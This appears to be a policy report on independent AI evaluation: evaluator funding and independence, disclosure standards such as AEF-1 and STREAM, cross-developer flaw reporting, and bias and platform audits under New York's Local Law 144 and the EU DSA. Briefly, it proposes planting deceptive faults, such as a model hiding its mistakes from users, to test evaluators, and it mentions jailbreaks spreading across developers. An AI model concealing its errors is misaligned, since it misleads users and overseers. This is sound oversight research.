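Koivula and Tlaie propose a fund that would select and pay the evaluators. Leading AI companies would contribute 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million each at 2025 levels. Koivula and Tlaie chose a percentage so that the fund would grow with the industry, and say the amount is comparable to what large listed companies pay for financial audits. Anthropic and Accenture's plans work out to $200 million a year each, but that money is for building capacity, so it isn't directly comparable to fees.

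The fund's power to choose evaluators matters more than its pooling of companies' money. If companies paid into a common fund but still chose their evaluators, an evaluator could lose its next job over a harsh report, just as it can now. Koivula and Tlaie want an independent nonprofit to run the fund with advice from industry and civil society. They also want a protected channel for evaluators to report interference, with penalties for companies that retaliate.

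One proposal is for the Frontier Model Forum to convene the founding members and provide the fund's first money. That would be quick, but the Forum represents the developers. If it wrote the rules for choosing evaluators, developers would keep much of the influence that the fund is supposed to remove. They could also threaten to stop contributing, whereas a legal levy would be harder to escape.

Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a Washington think tank, also wants companies and governments to pool money for evaluators. She told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators should share their results so that others can judge the quality of their work. Sharing results would be a weaker but much cheaper version of Gujarat's re-checks.

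Koivula and Tlaie also propose rotating evaluators after a set period, as the UK requires for listed companies' auditors. An evaluator that knows it must leave has less reason to please the developer. But evaluators need time to learn a developer's systems, so frequent rotation would use up the field's limited capacity. There are also so few developers and evaluators that an evaluator could return to the same developer a few years later, and knowing this would give it a reason to keep the developer happy.

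Governments can pay evaluators directly, as the UK does through its AI Security Institute. The institute doesn't need fees from developers, but it still depends on them for access, and the White House's request showed that it can lose that access for political reasons too. Public or pooled funding doesn't remove the value of access from *V* unless developers are also required to admit whichever qualified evaluator the government or fund sends.

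### Licensed evaluators and the credit-rating precedent

Fathom has instead proposed a market in which evaluators would compete to develop better ways of measuring safety. Governments would set safety outcomes and license independent verification organisations to check whether developers meet them. A developer that opted in and passed would get some protection from lawsuits. An organisation that failed to uphold the government's standards could lose its licence. Freedman told CNBC that without government oversight, evaluators could come to depend on large AI companies for revenue and "start rubber-stamping stuff".

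Scholl, in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, expects auditors to compete on speed and cost. A developer that needs a certificate has little reason to pay for a more thorough test than the rules require. Customers may not demand one either, because much of the harm from an unsafe model could fall on other people. Someone buying a building wants it to meet a strict fire code, but a company buying an AI system might prefer the one with more features.

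His main precedent is the credit-rating agencies, which judge how likely borrowers are to repay. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bundled loans into securities and paid agencies to rate them. If an agency wouldn't give a bundle the top rating, the bank could take it to a competitor that would. The agencies had government approval, but this did little to prevent inflated ratings, because the penalties came years later and were never large enough to threaten the firms. An agency that refused to inflate its ratings would have lost business immediately.

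A developer can benefit from shopping around even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose a model has a serious fault, and each of three evaluators has an independent 20% chance of missing it. A developer that hires one evaluator has a 20% chance of getting a clean report. If it hires all three and can choose which report to publish, its chance of having a clean one rises to 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. Evaluators that use similar methods would tend to miss the same faults, so the real gain would be smaller. Requiring developers to disclose every evaluation they commission would remove much of that gain, but the rule would have to override contracts that let developers keep results confidential.

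The credit-rating precedent fits a licensed market better than it fits AI evaluation today. Banks needed high ratings to sell many of their securities, while AI developers can usually release a model without outside approval. Several leading evaluators are also nonprofits that don't compete on price. Both conditions could change once a certificate brings legal protection and for-profit firms start selling it. The threat of losing a licence would help only if the government can detect a bad evaluation quickly and is willing to act. Scholl notes that governments have been reluctant to let large accounting firms fail, and that the accountants of the collapsed crypto exchange FTX paid a fine of just $745,000.

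Random assignment would stop developers from shopping around for evaluators. Scholl objects that it would also destroy the competition meant to make evaluators improve, since they would get work however well they did it. But Gujarat's auditors received random assignments and, in the second year, higher pay for accuracy. Evaluators could similarly compete if the assigning body gave more work to those with the best records.

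That body would need a way to measure evaluators' accuracy without waiting for a disaster. One option is to plant known faults in a test model, such as a tendency to hide its mistakes from users, and see which evaluators find them. The evaluators would have to be unable to tell the test from a real assignment, or they would try harder on it.

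## Disclosure standards and flaw reports

Until someone tests evaluators with planted faults, readers have to judge an evaluation mostly by what the evaluator writes about it. A score of 80% on a virology test means little to a reader who doesn't know which version of the model was tested, whether its safeguards were on, or who paid for the evaluation. Several groups have therefore drawn up lists of what evaluators should disclose. The lists overlap only partly, so an evaluator that follows more than one has to prepare some answers separately.

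### What AEF-1 requires

Evaluators that follow AEF-1 complete a checklist on whether their evaluation met the standard's minimum conditions. SecureBio, which helped develop the standard, groups its practices under five headings: access and resources, conflicts of interest, control of the analysis, methods and results, and sensitive information.

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) summarises the minimum access as open-ended queries to the model, enough computing power to explore and repeat tests, and enough time for a thorough assessment. Access to the model's internal workings is ideal but not essential. SecureBio asks the developer for a version of the model as close as possible to the one customers will get, and for another without safety filters or safety training. SecureBio then reports which version it used for each test and whether access was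 too limited to assess something important.

According to the text that Bak-Coleman quotes, the developer must not exercise "organizational or financial control over the evaluator". The evaluator must also disclose other potential conflicts of interest, such as a competitor owning shares in the evaluator. SecureBio states in every public report whether it received funding.

The checklist's question about employment covers only jobs that staff hold during the evaluation. Bak-Coleman found that one evaluator on METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic was in talks with the company about a job, yet METR answered "No" to that question. He cites METR's disclosures for this, so METR seems to have told readers more than the checklist required. He also found that a researcher who had recently left OpenAI worked on an earlier METR report covering the company, and that the report's checklist didn't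 mention the researcher's old job.

Scientific journals deal with this by setting a time limit. *PNAS*, for example, treats interests from the 48 months before submission as relevant. AEF-1 could do the same with one extra question, which would add little work.

Bak-Coleman also objects that AEF-1 doesn't expressly stop a developer's competitor from controlling the evaluator. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire now works as an assessor inside OpenAI. If Anthropic still holds its stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but wouldn't bar the assessment. The public announcements don't establish that Anthropic controls Goodfire. Disclosure is probably enough for a minority stake, because a ban would exclude specialists who are hard to replace, but control by a competitor would be harder to excuse.

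Under its third heading, control of the analysis, SecureBio chooses its own methods and decides how to interpret and write up the evidence in its public reports. The AI Evaluator Forum wants companies to go further and encourage embedded evaluators to say where they disagree with one another or with the company's staff. A single agreed conclusion can hide a disagreement about whether a result is alarming.

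Under methods and results, SecureBio lists the tests it ran, the software and settings it used, the scores, and how long it had access. It also plans to say which of its tests are private, which it shares with collaborators, and which are public. This helps readers judge whether a high score might come from leaked answers.

AEF-1's last subject, sensitive information, includes the redaction rules that SecureBio applies to its reports. Redactions can be extensive. METR concluded in its November report that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote in a post carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the company had "redacted a lot" and that this made METR's work harder to check. He said the details behind the speedup were commercially sensitive and could also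 help others go faster, which would worsen the risks that worried METR. Because both reasons apply to the same details, outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic would have redacted them for commercial reasons alone.

### How disclosure can help an evaluator

A duty to publish the access window helps the evaluator negotiate for more time. Before it signs a contract, it can tell the developer that its report will state the number of days, compare them with the standard, and list the questions it had no time to answer. The developer then has to choose between granting a few more days and having its refusal made public. SecureBio's disclosure about Astra let readers see how little time it had and that it had cut the assessment to fit. An evaluator that makes the same disclosure for every client can also present it as routine, which is easier than complaining about one company.

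The contract has to allow this disclosure, and under OpenAI's published clauses the evaluator would need permission. Disclosure also has little effect if nobody reacts to it. If every report on a major model discloses a window of about a week, readers may start to regard a week as normal, and a developer can still choose a less demanding evaluator. The rule would have more effect if regulators or large customers refused to rely on reports that omit the window.

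Adan and colleagues point out that AEF-1 assumes the evaluator has enough access to carry out an assessment. An organisation that never gets that access has no report to attach a checklist to. The researchers studied 12 African evaluation projects and three joint tests by government AI institutes. In a 2025 joint exercise on AI agents, led by Singapore and the UK, Kenya's institute wrote new tasks on fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili, but there is no record of it running any of the models.

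In the cases where evaluators designed tests but didn't control the computing power, data, funding or model access they needed, they had at most partial independence. AEF-1 could help a Kenyan evaluator describe such an arrangement to readers, but it wouldn't give the evaluator the means to repeat the test.

### STREAM and the international network's guidance

STREAM is a narrower standard for reporting benchmark tests of a model's chemical and biological weapons capabilities. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) wrote *STREAM (ChemBio)* mainly for developers' model reports, but outside evaluators can use it too. They consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies, and provide a three-page template. The standard covers only the quality of reporting, so a complete report of a bad test could still meet it.

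A report that follows STREAM explains which threat a test is relevant to, what results would rule a dangerous capability in or out, and what a typical question and response look like. It describes how people or software graded the answers, how the testers tried to draw out the model's abilities, and how humans performed on the same test. It then states the overall conclusion, what evidence would prove that conclusion wrong, and how models are expected to perform in the near future. It also covers any notable disagreements and how long people had to interpret the results before release.

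The time available to interpret results is separate from the time an evaluator has access to the model. An evaluator could have a model for three weeks and deliver its results the evening before launch. AEF-1's disclosures would show the three weeks of access, while STREAM's would show that nobody had time to act on the results.

The third set of instructions comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), formerly the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its members are the European Union and nine countries, including the US, the UK and Kenya. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), which the network completed in July, is a best-practice guide for outside evaluators who run existing tests graded by software. It doesn't cover attempts to break a model's safeguards, tests of AI agents, studies with human participants,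 or the interpretation of results. The UK's AI Security Institute expects agreement on such practices to make evaluations easier to compare.

Within those limits, the network wants evaluators to keep very detailed records. They should document each prompt change, the reason for it, and its effect on the results. They should also record the settings they tried and rejected and the exact version of their code, and keep full logs of the model's answers and the automated grader's decisions. Evaluators would keep much of this for later checks and wouldn't necessarily publish it all.

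The table compares the main items. The first column of requirements shows how SecureBio applies AEF-1.

| Item | AEF-1, as applied by SecureBio | STREAM checklist | NAAIMES guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model version and safeguards | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Prompts, tools and settings | Yes | Yes | Yes, including rejected settings |
| Results | Yes | Yes, with uncertainty and number of runs | Yes, with uncertainty |
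| Checks on grading | Not listed | Yes | Yes |
| Comparison with humans | Not listed | Yes, or a reason for its absence | To be considered |
| Access window | Yes, with its likely effect on the risk judgment | Only the time for interpreting results | Not listed |
| Funding and conflicts | Yes | Not listed | Not listed |
| Effect of redactions | Yes | Outside statement about hazardous details | Not listed |
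| Results that would rule a danger in or out | Not listed | Yes | Outside its scope |
| Full logs and code version | Not listed | Not listed | Yes |

An evaluator can write the first three rows once and use them for all three sets of requirements. It also has to prepare information about its independence for AEF-1, thresholds and predictions for STREAM, and detailed logs for the network's guidance. The three sets have different purposes, so merging them completely would produce a very long form, and few evaluations would need all of it.

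A short set of common disclosures would be more practical. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation department (ISED), proposes that evaluators disclose at least the purpose of the test, the method, the model and its settings, the limits and uncertainty of the results, and any conflicts of interest. Evaluators could put these five items at the start of every report and then add whatever a particular standard or client requires.

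### What the reporting costs

There is little evidence on how long these disclosures take or whether they help readers judge an evaluation. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* that few existing resources for evaluating AI present evidence that they are usable or effective in practice. McCaslin and colleagues cite older fields that have benefited from reporting standards, such as clinical medicine, but drug trials last much longer than most AI evaluations, which leaves more time for paperwork.

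Researchers could test whether the details STREAM calls for help experts find errors in evaluations. They could plant serious errors in some of a set of evaluations, then give two groups of experts reports on the whole set, with those details in only one group's copies. If that group found no more of the errors than the other, the extra writing would be hard to justify. The study could also record how long the reports took to write.

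The length of the STREAM checklist gives a rough idea of the work involved. It has 18 questions for each benchmark with one grading method and a human comparison, plus five about interpretation that the evaluator can answer once for the whole report. A report on ten such benchmarks would therefore need 185 answers. If each took ten minutes, a figure assumed for illustration, the evaluator would spend about 31 hours on them. That is almost a third of the 100 testing hours available to the team of five in the earlier four-day example.

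The next report should be much quicker. About 12 of the 18 questions are about the test itself, such as how its designers wrote the grading criteria, and most of those answers stay the same from one model to the next. The evaluator would need about 65 new answers, which would take 11 hours at the same pace. An evaluator that builds new tests for each model would save less time.

Software can reduce the work further. The network recommends evaluation programs such as Inspect, which log results as the tests run. These programs can record when an evaluator changed a prompt, but the evaluator still has to explain the change.

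Some of the guidance can also make test results less precise. To stop evaluators from tuning their prompts to the same questions they report on, the network suggests using 70–80% of a test's questions for tuning and keeping 20–30% for the final result. If a model answers about half of a 100-question test correctly, the margin of error at 95% confidence is about 10 percentage points either way. If only 25 of those questions are kept for the final result, it is about 20 points. The split prevents a real mistake, but on a small test it can leave the evaluator unable to tell two quite different models apart. The network calls its percentages a rule of thumb and says the absolute number of questions is usually what matters.

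A template can also fit an evaluation badly. The three SecureBio scientists who questioned GPT-5.5 by hand chose their questions as they went along, so readers would learn very little about their work from a field for the number of test items. Readers would instead need an account of the scientists' expertise, the subjects they tried, and why they stopped. The AI Security Institute lists the flexibility of report templates as an open question because evaluators may need to do many kinds of tests. STREAM sensibly lets authors explain why a human comparison would be inappropriate or impractical. Other standards could allow such an explanation for any field.

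The network has also not settled which of its practices evaluators with few resources should prioritize, or whether cheaper versions of a test count as good practice. A small evaluator that can't do everything has to decide for itself what to omit, and critics can then fault it for any omission.

### Details that are dangerous or spoil a test

Some details are too hazardous to publish, such as the questions and answers that best demonstrate a model's skill with biological weapons. McCaslin and colleagues recommend leaving these details out of the public report and giving them to an independent third party, such as a government AI institute, which would then provide a statement for the report. Readers would then know that someone outside the company had seen the evidence.

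This solution uses the time of another scarce group of experts. An outside evaluator might also need the developer's permission to show the details to the institute, unless the evaluator's contract already named the institute.

Disclosure can also ruin a test for later use. SecureBio reports overall scores so that developers can't identify the individual tasks a model failed and train it to pass them. It doesn't give companies the solutions to its private tests. It puts unique strings of text, known as canary strings, in its tests and looks for leaked tasks. It also regularly compares models' scores on the questions it shares with their scores on a set it shares with nobody.

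These precautions make the results harder to check. If ten faulty questions account for most of a model's failures, an outsider who sees only the overall score can't discover that. STREAM requires an example question, and an evaluator can use a retired one to avoid spoiling a live test. One example can show readers what kind of task the model faced, but they would need a larger sample to judge the quality of the test. An independent reviewer who inspected the private questions under a confidentiality agreement could judge it better than the public.

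### Reporting flaws in released models

Academics, customers and professional evaluators also find flaws in models after release, often without a contract with the developer. They face legal risks, which a safe harbour would reduce, and the practical problem of getting their reports to everyone who needs them.

Software security has dealt with similar problems for much longer. At an online workshop in October 2024, Casey Ellis, the founder of the bug-reporting company Bugcrowd, argued that finding AI vulnerabilities is much like finding software vulnerabilities. Jonathan Spring of the US cybersecurity agency CISA wanted both kinds of report to go through an integrated system, according to Freedom to Tinker's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations (Part 2)* (2024).

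Rumman Chowdhury, chief executive of the nonprofit Humane Intelligence, saw a larger difference. According to Freedom to Tinker's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations (Part 1)* (2024), she said that AI systems are probabilistic and that the harm they do and its causes are hard to pin down. Her point applies to a chatbot that gives worse medical advice to people who write in a dialect. Correcting one line of code would not fix that, and the developer may dispute that it is a flaw.

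The workshop's organisers noted that general-purpose AI still lacked the reporting systems and rewards of software security. Programmes such as OpenAI's have since filled part of that gap, but one company's programme doesn't help much when a flaw affects several companies. The same jailbreak may work on models from six developers, and whoever finds it then has to locate each developer's reporting channel, check whether it accepts that kind of flaw, complete a form and answer the team's questions. If documenting the jailbreak takes ten hours and dealing with each developer takes four, the whole job takes 34 hours, and someone working unpaid may well stop after the first report.

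*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposed a standard form for reporting AI flaws and shared infrastructure for coordinating disclosure among the affected organisations. With one form and one channel, a person reporting a jailbreak to six developers might need ten hours to document it, four to submit the report, and one per developer for questions about individual models, or 20 hours in total. The time saved over reporting to each developer separately would grow with the number of developers.

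A useful flaw report form would need some of the same information as an evaluation report, including the model version, settings, exact prompt, and numbers of attempts and successes. The attempt and success counts help a developer reproduce a rare failure. If a jailbreak works 3% of the time and an engineer tries it 20 times, there is a 54% chance that it never works. An engineer who didn't know the success rate could easily close the report as a false alarm.

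Coordination would also help with timing. If the finder publishes as soon as the first developer fixes the flaw, criminals can use it against the other five. If the finder waits for all six, the public won't hear about it until the slowest developer has fixed it. A coordinator could set one deadline for everyone and extend it only for a good reason. It could also notify companies that build products on the affected models, which the finder may not know about.

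The coordinator would hold a list of unfixed flaws in many of the world's most widely used AI systems, so it would need excellent security. It would also have to persuade developers to report weaknesses to a body that works with their competitors. For security flaws, it could draw on existing specialists such as the AI Security Incident Response Team at Carnegie Mellon University. It would also need people who could pass reports of other flaws to psychologists or other experts.

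## Audits whose content is fixed by law

Evaluators can decline to follow a voluntary standard such as AEF-1 or STREAM, but a law can fix what auditors calculate, what they report and even how they word the conclusion. New York City's Local Law 144 has required bias audits of automated hiring tools since July 2023 and prescribes a short calculation for them. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires the largest online platforms to undergo an independent audit every year, in which the auditor must give an opinion on whether the platform meets its obligations under the Act.

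### The New York calculation

New York City's Local Law 144 applies to employers and employment agencies that use an "automated employment decision tool" to hire or promote people in the city. They may use the tool only if an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. They must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection specified the audit's calculations in rules it adopted in April 2023.

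For a tool that decides which applicants go forward, the auditor calculates each group's selection rate, the share of its applicants who advance. For a tool that scores applicants, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scores above the median for the whole sample. Either rate then goes into the impact ratio:

impact ratio = the group's rate ÷ the highest rate of any group

The auditor does this by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. Here is an invented example with 400 applicants and, for simplicity, two racial groups:

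| Group | Applicants | Advanced | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 200 | 76 | 38% | 1.00 |
| Women | 200 | 66 | 33% | 0.87 |
| White | 200 | 78 | 39% | 1.00 |
| Black | 200 | 64 | 32% | 0.82 |
| White men | 100 | 40 | 40% | 1.00 |
| White women | 100 | 38 | 38% | 0.95 |
| Black men | 100 | 36 | 36% | 0.90 |
| Black women | 100 | 28 | 28% | 0.70 |

US regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule. Only Black women fall below 0.8 here. An auditor who looked at sex and race separately would have missed this, so requiring the combined categories is a strength of the city's method. But the city sets no minimum ratio, so this employer could publish its 0.70 and keep using the tool.

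A fixed formula can also save auditors work. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, describe software that their audit firm, Eticas.ai, built to streamline compliance with the law. While automating the tests, they also found that the data and metrics the city requires have problems that software can't fix.

The formula can miss disparities when an employer considers only the highest scorers. If an employer interviews the top 5%, men could be three times as likely as women to reach that group, but the audit would still report a perfect ratio of 1.00 if both were equally likely to score above the median. The rules leave other choices to the auditor. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules don't specify whether the audit covers the tool alone, the whole hiring decision, or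 part of it. Auditors may examine other features of the tool, but clients don't have to pay for that.

### What the auditors said

For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 17 experts and practitioners between July 2023 and January 2024. Most sold audits or related services, and they came from data-science firms, law firms, consultancies and compliance-software companies. Not every auditor with a published audit agreed to take part. Most of the auditors who did liked the spirit of the law but didn't think it worked very well.

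Auditors often found it harder to get the data than to do the calculations. The law places duties on the employer, but the employer usually leases its tool from a vendor, which holds much of the data and has no duty to hand it over. "Our only adversarial or third party was the vendor," one auditor said, explaining that the firm had to be "kind of aggressive" to get what it needed. Two others had trouble with non-disclosure agreements between their clients and the vendors, which can evidently block an auditor's access to data even though the auditor never signed them. These negotiations made audits take longer.

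Clients' records had gaps too. Some clients had never collected applicants' race or sex and took this to mean that their tools couldn't be biased. The city forbids auditors to guess these characteristics, but interviewees said the practice persisted, and that the guesses were often based on applicants' names. One client had no data on sex and assumed a 50/50 split because the national population is about half male. An impact ratio calculated from that assumption looks as precise in a table as one calculated from real records.

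The rules also give little guidance on which data to sample. One interviewee said an auditor acting in bad faith could very easily pick rows that produced excellent results. When the law prescribes a method, auditors have extra work whenever the regulator revises it. The city switched from averages to medians during the process, which one interviewee said caused delays.

Auditors and their clients also had to work out whom the law covered. A tool counts only if it "substantially" assists or replaces human judgment, meaning the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers can therefore lease the same software and only one may need an audit. Employers decide for themselves whether their use of a tool meets this test. Interviewees who knew how the city had drafted the law said that vendors and large employers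 had lobbied to weaken it.

The word "independent" caused similar trouble. The law bars auditors from having a financial stake in the tool or the employer, but it doesn't specify what qualifications they need. Some employers had another internal department do the audit and called it independent. Interviewees disagreed about whether an auditor may also advise the client. US law bars financial auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit, and two interviewees thought bias auditors were departing from that practice. Another said that working closely with clients on their data improved the audit, which is plausible when records are as poor as some of these clients' were.

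Besides the required table, many interviewees sold help with data management, staff training, legal advice, and preparation for other laws. Two said this work made more money than the audit, which a client might buy once a year or only once. Some of it probably also did more good than the audit. One auditor said the process gave companies a single document describing their AI system and a common language for discussing it. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024), written by practising auditors, also sets out wider criteria for audits under the New York law, on the ground that purely mathematical measures don't capture all the effects of bias. However, a firm that hopes to sell a client other services has one more reason not to upset the client with its audit.

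### Few audits in public

Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024, *Null Compliance*) had 155 students look for audits as job applicants would, to find out how many employers were complying. In October and November 2023 the students searched the websites and job listings of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. They and the researchers found 18 audit reports and 13 notices telling candidates about a tool. Only 11 employers had published both. Among the 267 employers with open jobs in the city, there were 14 reports and 12 notices.

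These figures don't show that the other employers broke the law. If the researchers found no report, the employer might not use such a tool, might have decided that its tool falls outside the definition, or might have hidden the report where a job seeker wouldn't find it. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". Outsiders can count the employers that comply but can't tell which of the rest should have. Of the 26 employers that replied when the researchers contacted them, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. Most employers in the sample recruit from Cornell University, so the sample may not represent employers such as warehouses or restaurants.

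Several audit providers said that clients had paid for an audit of a tool the law covered and then declined to post the audit. Wright and colleagues also know of one employer that took down a report showing ratios below 0.8 for two groups, though the employer may have stopped using the tool.

An employer can have a rational motive to hide a bad result. The city can fine it between $500 and $1,500 per violation per day, so a single continuing violation could cost at most $547,500 a year. Publishing a ratio of 0.70 could give federal regulators or rejected applicants evidence for a discrimination case that costs much more. Wright and colleagues note that no federal safe harbour protects employers who publish. The auditor has found the problem, but the client controls another part of the formula for audit quality, the chance that anyone else learns of it.

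### Inside the published audits

For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) searched for longer and had found 44 reports containing 116 audits by early November 2024. They found audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500, America's largest companies by revenue. They found a 2024 successor for 13 of the 25 reports from 2023, although the law requires a new audit every year if the employer keeps using the tool.

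In one sample, 53% of audits had at least one impact ratio below 0.8. Wright and colleagues had earlier found nine such ratios out of 386, but their figure counts ratios, while the 53% counts audits. The 386 ratios came from 13 distinct reports, or about 30 per report. If every ratio had an independent 2.3% chance of falling below 0.8, about half of all audits with 30 ratios would contain at least one. Ratios within an audit aren't really independent, but the calculation shows that both findings can be true. Employers may also be hiding their worst audits, in which case both figures understate how often ratios fall below 0.8.

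Missing information makes many of the ratios unreliable. In 83% of the audits, some applicants had not given their race or sex. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter. If *s* members of a group advanced out of *n* known applicants, and another *x* applicants are unidentified, the group's true selection rate lies between these limits:

*s* ÷ (*n* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*) ÷ (*n* + *x*)

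The lower limit applies if all the unidentified applicants belong to the group and none advanced, and the upper limit applies if they all belong to it and all advanced. If 50 more people had applied in the earlier example without giving their race or sex, the selection rate for Black women could range from 19% to 52%. With the top group's rate held at 40%, the impact ratio for Black women could range from 0.47 to 1.30.

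On these extreme assumptions, 70% of the ratios that Gerchick and colleagues could test might be below 0.8. If the unidentified applicants instead had the same mix of races and sexes as everyone else, which is more realistic, 28% of the ratios might still be below 0.8.

The city also lets auditors leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, which avoids drawing conclusions from very few people. But Wright and colleagues found that employers had omitted 20% of ratios for this reason, mostly those for Indigenous groups. An auditor who pooled several years of data could report on some of these groups.

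Auditors applied the formula inconsistently. The city's definition compares each group's rate with the highest rate, so no ratio can exceed 1. Yet 54% of the audits contained a ratio above 1, generally because auditors disagreed about which groups to consider when choosing the highest rate. About 16% of the reports used "test data" instead of records of real applicants, which the city allows when there is too little real data. In one case the auditor produced applicants' scores with a random-number generator, which can test the arithmetic but not the tool.

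Vendors can use thin audits to make strong claims. One wrote that its audit had ensured that no biases influenced its screening features, although the public version didn't give the number of applicants in each group. A job seeker would reasonably conclude that the tool was unbiased. This may be worse than having no audit, because an applicant who knows that nobody has checked a tool isn't falsely reassured.

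### Who checked the employers

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published a review of the city's enforcement of the law. The review covered July 2023 to June 2025, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the city's handling of complaints and the accuracy of its compliance checks.

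*NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a vendor's blog post, reports that the city reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the state's auditors found at least 17. The city received only two complaints. The auditors also made 12 test calls to check whether complaints would reach the right department, and three of the calls did.

Wright and colleagues explain that the city relies on complaints to start enforcement, but applicants can hardly complain about software they don't know exists. According to the comptroller's summary, reproduced by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the city had particular trouble spotting violations when employers didn't disclose their use of AI or post an audit. An employer that did neither therefore faced less risk of enforcement than one that published an incomplete audit.

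The city has agreed to adopt most of the comptroller's recommendations. DCI Consulting and DLA Piper expect tougher enforcement, although both sell services to employers worried about it. DCI Consulting produced a fifth of the audit reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected.

Several weaknesses would be easy to fix. Gerchick and colleagues want employers to file each audit with the enforcement agency, which would publish them all in one place in a standard, machine-readable format. Auditors would have slightly more formatting to do, but researchers could compare tools without spending hundreds of hours searching, and employers would find it harder to quietly replace an old audit. Wright and colleagues want the law to cover any tool that scores or ranks applicants, whatever weight the employer claims to give the result.

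### Yearly audits of large platforms

The Digital Services Act requires far more of auditors. Article 37 requires a yearly audit of very large online platforms and search engines, meaning those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) explains that the auditor has to assess with "a reasonable level of assurance" whether the company complies with all its obligations under the Act. These range from publishing an accurate transparency report to reducing "systemic risks", such as threats to elections. Auditors can check some of these obligations in an afternoon but have to use judgment to assess others.

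Reasonable assurance means a high but not absolute level of confidence. To reach it, auditors divide the chance of a mistake into parts. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) describes how the European Commission's draft rules for these audits did the same. Inherent risk is the chance that a service like this one would break the rule if nobody tried to prevent it. Control risk is the chance that the company's own checks would fail to stop the violation. Detection risk is the chance that the auditor would then miss it. In the usual simplified model, the auditor multiplies them:

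audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

Suppose an auditor wants no more than a 5% chance of passing a company that has broken a rule. With an inherent risk of 50% and a control risk of 40%, it can accept a detection risk of 25%. If the company's checks are so poor that control risk is 80%, the auditor has to halve its detection risk to 12.5% by testing more. The law therefore fixes the level of confidence, while the amount of testing depends on the client. This matches effort to risk better than New York's single table does, but the auditor has to estimate the risks and can save money by estimating them low.

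*Doing Audits Right* (2025) examines the role of sampling in these audits, where testing can take a lot of time. Suppose an auditor checks 400 of a platform's decisions to remove or keep a post and finds that 5% were wrong. The true error rate is probably between about 3% and 7%. But if one decision in a hundred concerns a post in Estonian, the sample will contain only about four of them, far too few to judge how the platform treats Estonian speakers. Checking 400 decisions in each of the EU's 24 official languages would mean reading 9,600, which would take 800 hours at five minutes each.

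### The report and the auditor's independence

The Act lists what every report must contain, and the Commission's detailed rules supply a template. *Auditing Recommender Systems* (2023) reproduces much of the list, which includes the period covered, the main findings, any third parties the auditor consulted, and an opinion. The opinion must be "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". If it is not "positive", the auditor must recommend specific measures and a timetable. An auditor that couldn't examine something, or couldn't reach an opinion, must explain why.

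That last duty is useful because it lets an auditor under the DSA tell readers that the company withheld evidence. In New York, an auditor that didn't get a vendor's data could end up with no audit at all or one based on weaker data. A missing opinion can also mean that the legal duty was too vague to test. Platforms have to take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against systemic risks, and an auditor has to decide what that means for a particular company. If the auditor uses the company's own definition, it is checking the company against a standard the company set.

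The Act also requires platforms to give auditors access to all relevant data and premises and to answer their questions, rights that New York's auditors never had. *The EU Digital Services Act* (2025) notes that companies must act on the auditor's recommendations if the opinion isn't "positive". Even "positive with comments" therefore creates work for the client, so the client has a reason to press for a plain "positive".

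Article 37 limits that pressure. A firm can't do the audit if it sold the platform other services related to the same matters in the previous 12 months, and it must promise not to sell them for 12 months afterwards. It can audit the same platform for no more than ten years in a row, and its fee can't depend on the result. These rules would have stopped some of the New York auditors from selling advice alongside their audits. But the platform still chooses and pays its auditor, and the firm can still sell it unrelated services. The prospect of up to ten years of audits also gives the firm a reason to keep the platform happy.

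Large accounting firms won prominent DSA audits. EY audited Facebook, Instagram and Pinterest, and KPMG audited TikTok. Groves and colleagues found that the management consultancies offering DSA audits were not doing any audits in New York at the time. The prescribed content probably explains much of the difference. A small data-science firm can calculate impact ratios, while a firm that gives reasonable assurance on dozens of legal duties needs lawyers, engineers and many people to check samples, and benefits from having given that kind of assurance before.

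There is less evidence on how well these audits work. *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) examined four of the first-round audit reports, which platforms published in late 2024, including those on Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. It paid particular attention to recommender systems, the software that decides what users see. Platforms must offer users a feed that isn't based on profiling them. An auditor could reach a "positive" conclusion after only confirming on screen that the setting exists, or after testing whether it works, which requires setting up accounts and comparing what they receive.

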